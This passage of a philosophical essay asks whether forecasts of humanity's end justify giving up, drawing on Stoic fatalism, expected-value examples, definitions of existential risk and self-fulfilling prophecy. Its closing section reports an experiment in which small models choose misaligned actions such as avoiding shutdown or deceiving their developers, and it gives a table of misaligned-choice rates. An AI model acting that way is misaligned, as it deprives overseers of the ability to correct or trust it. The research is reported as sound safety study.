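The best reply comes from Chrysippus, a Stoic of the third century BC who believed that fate governs everything. He said that some events are fated only together with others. If Laius is fated to father Oedipus, he must still sleep with a woman to do so, and if Milo is fated to wrestle at Olympia, he still needs an opponent. Likewise, a man may be fated both to call the doctor and to recover because he called. The first step of the argument is mistaken because "you will recover" doesn't imply "you would recover whatever you did".

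Chrysippus contrasted such events with simple ones, which happen whatever anyone does. Cicero's example is that Socrates will die on a certain day. O'Keefe (2024), in *Notes to Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism*, calls this a poor choice, since the day depends on what Socrates does. A better example is that he will die at some time. Similarly, humanity's end at some time in the next few trillion years is probably a simple event, but its end in this century is not.

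Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, give a reason to think that human choices would be among the causes of an early end. Nature has changed little in the past hundred centuries, and in none of them did it wipe us out. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of an event that has never happened in $n$ trials as

$$\frac{1}{n+2},$$

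which for a hundred centuries is just under 1 per cent. Counting all 3,000 or so centuries of our species would lower it to about 0.03 per cent. The record is a little flattering, because nobody would be here to count if it had gone differently. Still, if humanity ends by 2100, people will very probably have done something to bring it about, and they could have done something else.

Other ancient philosophers disagreed with Chrysippus about why the argument fails. Aristotle, on the usual interpretation, denied that "there will be a sea battle tomorrow" is true or false today, and Epicurus held a similar view. Carneades, who led Plato's Academy in the second century BC, accepted that such statements are already true but denied that their truth makes anything happen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ancient Theories of Freedom and Determinism* explains his point with a cancer patient.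 If the patient will recover, then "he will recover" is true now, but the treatment, rather than the truth of that sentence, will cure him.

Carneades also thought Chrysippus had answered too quickly. He argued that if earlier causes fix everything, nothing is in our power, including whether we call the doctor. This is a serious problem about free will, but it doesn't make the idle argument sound. A chess program's moves are determined by its code and the position on the board, yet its calculations still matter, because it would play much worse without them.

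### What will happen and what ought to happen

Even certainty about the future wouldn't settle what we should want. David Hume complained in 1740 that moral writers move from "is" to "ought" without explaining the step, and moving from "will be" to "ought to be" has the same problem. In the summer of 1940, many well-informed people wrongly expected Germany to win the war, but that forecast gave them no reason to think a German victory would be good.

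The slide is tempting because people like to be on the winning side, and Kulveit lists this among the pressures that help successionism spread. He adds that we should distrust anyone who claims to know the arc of history, because every genocidal ideology has made the same claim. Their record shows how much people will excuse once they believe that history requires it, though it doesn't show that every such claim is false.

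A better argument for giving up uses the principle, usually associated with Immanuel Kant, that "ought" implies "can". Nobody has a duty to do the impossible, so if we can't prevent the end of humanity, we have no duty to prevent it.

This is correct, but very little follows from it. A doctor who can't save a patient no longer has a duty to save her, but he still has a duty to treat her pain, and he needn't be pleased that she is dying. How the principle applies also depends on who "we" are. One person can't lift a car off an injured cyclist, but six people can, and each of them ought to help if the others will. Nearly everyone, including most heads of government, can truthfully say "I can't stop this", but they might still be able to stop it together.

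Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* largely accepts Land's account of where technology is going but rejects the inference. Its author thinks people call the outcome inevitable to demoralise opponents. If the gods have a plan that you can't change, he replies, "maybe it's not your problem", and you can get on with living well and making something beautiful. This is good advice for someone who really can do nothing, but it would be an excuse for anyone else, so we need to know how sure people must be that they can do nothing before the advice applies.

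### Three projects

Suppose a foundation can afford one of three projects. Project A is an archive that will do 100 units of good if humanity lasts and none if it doesn't. Project B is a clinic that will do 40 units of good in the next few years, whatever happens later. Project C is safety research that raises the chance that humanity lasts by one percentage point.

If $p$ is the chance that humanity lasts, A is worth $100p$ on average and B is worth 40, so A is the better choice only if $p$ is above 40 per cent. If humanity's lasting is worth $V$, then C is worth

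$$(p+0.01)V-pV=0.01V,$$

and $p$ has dropped out. The table takes $V$ to be 10,000 units.

| Chance that humanity lasts | A: archive | B: clinic | C: safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90 | 40 | 100 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| 30% | 30 | 40 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 40 | 100 |

A pessimist should therefore prefer the clinic to the archive. But pessimism alone is no reason to drop the safety research, because raising humanity's chance of survival from 5 to 6 per cent is worth as much as raising it from 90 to 91 per cent.

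Adding a percentage point to humanity's chance of survival may be harder when that chance is very low, however. Perhaps research multiplies the odds by a fixed amount instead of adding a fixed number of points. A project that raises the chance from 50 to 51 per cent multiplies the odds by about 1.04. At a starting chance of 1 per cent, the same multiplication adds only 0.04 of a point, so the project is worth about a twenty-fifth as much. The same is true at 99 per cent, so on this assumption confidence that humanity will survive weakens the case for the project as much as confidence that it won't.

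Project C is worth nothing only if humanity's chance of surviving can't be changed at all. This is different from the chance being low, since someone could think humanity has a 70 per cent chance and that nothing anyone does will alter it. Even if the foundation is 90 per cent sure that the research is useless, C is still worth a tenth of its former value, or 10 units. That is a sensible reason to choose the clinic over C, but a foundation with money left over should still fund the research. The forecast justifies "stop resisting" only for someone who is certain that resistance can achieve nothing, and none of the forecasters' evidence comes near to supporting that certainty.

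No individual could hope to lower the risk by anything near one percentage point, either. But someone who lowered the risk to eight billion people by one in a billion would save eight lives on average, without counting anyone born later. She would receive almost none of this benefit herself. For this reason, Critch and Krueger quote Jason Matheny, who describes extinction risks as market failures, which governments may have to correct.

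### Five goals and four readings

Whether a goal still makes sense depends on how humanity ends. The table shows five example goals under each of the four readings, assuming that reading comes true within a few decades. Medical care serves people alive now, while legal protection and having children also serve the species. The archive and the work on successors' values are meant to carry human values forward.

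| Goal | Extinction | Transformation | Displacement | Conceptual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical care now | Shorter horizon; relieves pain until the end | Continues, with altered patients too | More urgent if those in charge won't provide it | Unaffected |
| Having children | Fails as a way to continue the species; a short life may still be good | The children may become something else | Still possible, though they will have less say | Unaffected |
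| A thousand-year archive | Fails unless successors can read it | Passes to altered descendants | Still has human readers, if those in charge preserve it | Needs new labels |
| Legal protection for unmodified people | Useful only until the end | More urgent for those who stay as they are | More urgent, but somebody must be able to enforce it | Needs a basis other than "human" |
| Shaping successors' values | Urgent beforehand if there will be successors; otherwise fails | More urgent | More urgent | "Human values" must be spelled out |

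Medical care is the goal least threatened by the prospect of extinction, of the five considered here. Hospice nurses already know that all their patients will die soon, and few people think their work is pointless. A forecast of extinction would put everyone in a position similar to those patients', though with longer to live. The forecast might weaken nurses' motivation, as Scheffler's conjecture suggests, but patients would need them just as much.

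Having children is a harder case, because a child may live through whatever is coming. Ignoring other causes of death, a child born today has a 96 per cent chance of reaching seventy if the risk of extinction is 5 per cent a century, and a 48 per cent chance if it is 10 per cent a decade. The second figure is frightening, but parents have faced similar odds before. In most societies before modern medicine, about half of all children died before they grew up. Their parents had little control over how many children they had, so this doesn't prove that they chose well. But few of us think that the children who died at ten had lives not worth living. A couple who want a child can reasonably have one even if the risk of extinction is quite high, unless they expect the end to be long and cruel.

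If a couple's goal is to continue the human species, the odds of humanity surviving matter more. Children who choose to become posthuman would satisfy parents who wanted their family to go on, but not parents who wanted it to stay human. Parents who are unsure which they want might find out only when a child decides to become posthuman.

A constant yearly risk of extinction reduces the archive's expected use but does not make the project worthless. With no such risk, an archive built to last a thousand years gives people a thousand years of use. At a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the average falls to about 632 years, and at 1 per cent to about 99. Someone who accepts the higher risk should therefore build it more cheaply and fill it with things people will need this century.

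She could also build it for other readers. In 1977 NASA attached records to the two Voyager spacecraft for a non-human audience, with greetings in 55 languages, music, and diagrams showing how to play the records. Machines trained on our writing would need much less help, because they already know our languages. But successors could be able to read an archive without caring about what is in it, so this goal depends partly on their values.

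Legal protection is urgent under displacement because people may not be able to obtain it later, but it is also the goal most likely to go unenforced. In 1992 Brazil marked out a territory for the Yanomami people where the law forbids outsiders to mine. By 2022 thousands of illegal gold miners had moved in, polluting the rivers and spreading malaria, and the government declared a health emergency in January 2023. The Yanomami had legal protection and some powerful allies, but for years nobody enforced the law. A charter for unmodified humans would also need an enforcer, and the only ones strong enough to enforce it might be the uploads or machines it was meant to restrain.

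People can try to shape their successors' values without accepting defeat, just as they can write a will without deciding to die. If humans stay in charge, they will be safer among machines that value honesty and leave others alone. If humans lose control, the same values may be all that protects them, and if humans die out, something they cared about may last. The goal is therefore useful unless nothing capable of having values remains. Choosing which values to pass on is difficult because people have never agreed about that among themselves. A short list that most people could accept would be better than a complete morality chosen by one company.

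### What counts as an existential catastrophe?

People who work to prevent an existential catastrophe may not be working to protect humans, because the usual definitions differ on whether humans must survive. In 2013 Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that threatens the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life", or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development. Critch and Krueger chose human extinction as their target because researchers can focus better on a concrete outcome and nearly everyone agrees that this one would be bad. They don't argue that other catastrophes matter less.

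Critch and Krueger aim to prevent human extinction, even if artificial successors would go on to build a civilisation full of science, friendship and joy. By Bostrom's definition, that outcome may not be a catastrophe, because intelligent life from Earth would have survived and be doing well. The two views also differ if machines with worthless aims keep ten billion humans comfortable forever and use the rest of the galaxy for nothing of value. Critch and Krueger's goal doesn't cover this case, because humans haven't gone extinct, while Bostrom would count the lost potential as a catastrophe.

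In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord defines existential risk in terms of the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. This sounds more human-centred than Bostrom's definition, but Ord says that "humanity" should include any new kinds of moral agents we give rise to. Someone could therefore support a research programme against existential risk for years before learning that its goal could be met in a world without people.

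Bostrom's wording has an advantage for anyone whose main goal is for human values to shape the future, because it covers futures in which humans survive but everything else goes wrong. It is the wrong wording for a treaty meant to protect people, which would have to mention both human survival and people's continuing ability to make decisions, since either could be lost without the other.

### Surviving and doing well

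In *Better Futures*, a series of essays that the research group Forethought published in 2025, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that people concerned about the long term have paid too much attention to survival. They should also work on making the future better if we do survive. He treats the expected value of the future as a product,

$$S\times F,$$

where $S$ is the chance of surviving and $F$ is how good the future would then be, as a fraction of the best we could feasibly achieve. MacAskill thinks we are much closer to the maximum for $S$ than for $F$. A rich and peaceful civilisation could still lose most of its possible value through one serious moral mistake, such as mistreating enormous numbers of digital minds.

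If $S$ (survival) is 80 per cent and $F$ (quality) is 10 per cent, adding a percentage point to $S$ raises the product by 0.001, while adding a point to $F$ raises it by 0.008, eight times as much. But if $S$ is only 5 per cent and $F$ is still 10 per cent, a point of survival raises the product twice as much as a point of quality. Work on quality is like the archive in the earlier example, because it helps only if somebody is around to benefit. People who are very pessimistic about survival therefore have less reason to follow MacAskill than people who are fairly confident of it.

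The estimate of $F$ also depends on a demanding standard. Someone who is content with a free and comfortable human world, and does not want to fill the galaxy with the best possible lives, might put $F$ at 90 per cent. If $S$ is 80 per cent, survival is then slightly more important.

Critics could add that attempts to improve the distant future usually lose their effect, since later generations make their own choices. MacAskill replies that this may be about to change. Advanced AI could let whoever is in power enforce their rules indefinitely, and governments may soon have to decide who owns the resources of space and what rights digital minds have. If he is right, both good and bad rules made now could last a very long time, which is a reason to prefer rules that later generations can revise.

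### Handing over the choice

Chin and colleagues argue that humanity could lose control by giving up its own goals, even if no machine seizes power. They define control to include being able to set and change goals as well as achieve them. A tourist who finds the road to the airport blocked can keep control of his holiday by taking another route or booking a later flight. If he gives up at the first obstacle, he has lost control, although nobody took it from him.

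They think an ideology that calls on humanity to let AI set its goals could soon catch on, and mention successionism and Way of the Future, a short-lived church devoted to an AI godhead. By their standard, people who say "it will happen, so stop resisting" would be helping to bring about the loss of control they claim only to predict.

A free decision to hand over the future is an exercise of control, as a successionist might answer, but it can also end that control, just as voters can freely elect a dictator and never have a meaningful vote again. Chin and colleagues require that people be able to change their goals, and after an irrevocable handover nobody could respond if it turned out to have been a mistake. They recommend that humanity change its goals slowly, with time to check whether the new ones actually benefit people, and they think the slowness of bodies such as the United Nations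 may be an advantage.

Control isn't always good, though. Chin and colleagues cite Sven Nyholm, who points out that self-control is usually admirable but control over other people can amount to slavery. If artificial minds turned out to be persons, keeping them as tools forever would be hard to defend. Humans can set their own goals without doing that. Two neighbouring countries can each decide their own future without either ruling the other, provided neither is strong and hostile enough to stop the other.

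People can also change a goal without abandoning it. If an archive will probably have no human readers, its builders can write for other readers. If a couple can't be sure of having grandchildren, they can still give a child a good life. People who adjust their plans this way are taking the forecast into account, and they can change course again if it proves wrong.

### Can the prediction make itself true?

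In 1948 the sociologist Robert Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that causes people to act in ways that make it true. Land's group called a similar idea "hyperstition". Predictions about humanity would most plausibly become self-fulfilling through competition.

In a simple example, two AI companies are deciding whether to pause. Each gets 10 if both pause, 0 if it pauses alone, and 6 if it carries on, whatever the other does. If a company thinks its rival will pause with probability $q$, it expects $10q$ from pausing, so it should pause only if $q$ is above 60 per cent. If both companies put $q$ at 50 per cent, both will carry on, and each will feel it was right about the other. If both had put it at 70 per cent, both would have paused and got 10 instead of 6. So "nobody will stop" can be true simply because everyone believes it. An agreement with inspections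 could change the outcome by changing what each company expects of the other, even if neither changes what it wants.

A prediction can also lead people to prevent what it predicts. In the 1990s, engineers warned that computers storing years as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong. Countries that spent much less also had few failures, so the warning was probably exaggerated as well as useful. A prediction of disaster can lead people to give up or to act, and we need evidence to know which is more common.

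The best evidence so far comes from *End of world beliefs are common*, in which the psychologist Matthew Billet and his colleagues report six pilot studies and a survey of 1,409 Americans. About a third of the Americans surveyed believed that the world would end in their lifetime. According to PsyPost's *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, the researchers doubted that such people just give up, so they also asked who or what would cause the end, how much influence the respondent had over it, and whether it would be good or bad.

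UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* reports that people who thought the end was near and that humans were causing it saw greater risks and supported more extreme action against them. People who thought divine forces controlled the end were less likely to support prevention. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a personal role in the apocalypse and expect a utopia afterwards can tolerate threats that distress others.

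These results suggest that the explanation attached to a forecast of extinction matters more than the forecast, not that fear of extinction generally makes people passive. If the explanation is that companies are building something they can't control, people have somebody to stop. Land's version, in which an inhuman process uses people as its vessel, is closer to divine control and may discourage people for the same reason, but nobody has tested that comparison. The survey measured support for action rather than action, and it can't show that the beliefs caused the support. For instance, people who already wanted strong climate policies may have been more willing to believe that humans were ending the world.

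AI provides a stranger route, because language models learn from what people write about AI. If thousands of stories and essays describe machines turning on their makers, a model asked to act as an AI assistant might learn to behave like those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained four models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and varied only the writing about AI in the training data. They then gave each model thousands of imaginary situations with two possible actions, one misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving its developers. They had written training documents for only some of the situations, to see whether any effect would spread to the rest.

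| Training data | Misaligned choices, situations with matching documents | Misaligned choices, situations held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The evidence that gloomy writing makes AI worse is mixed. Removing most writing about AI did reduce misaligned choices. But adding documents about badly behaved AI raised them only from 45 to 51 per cent, about the rate expected from random choice, and had no effect on the situations held back. After further training to turn the models into assistants, the one given the extra bad examples made fewer misaligned choices than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that having seen more bad behaviour may have made it easier to train away.

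The good examples had a much larger effect, and it lasted. After the further training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary model. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks the right answer may still act differently in real tasks. Even so, this is some of the first experimental evidence that people can influence the values of possible successors by what they write. Adding good examples also worked better than removing writing about AI, so people who fear that the prediction is self-fulfilling can keep discussing it and also describe in detail how an AI that respected human beings would behave.
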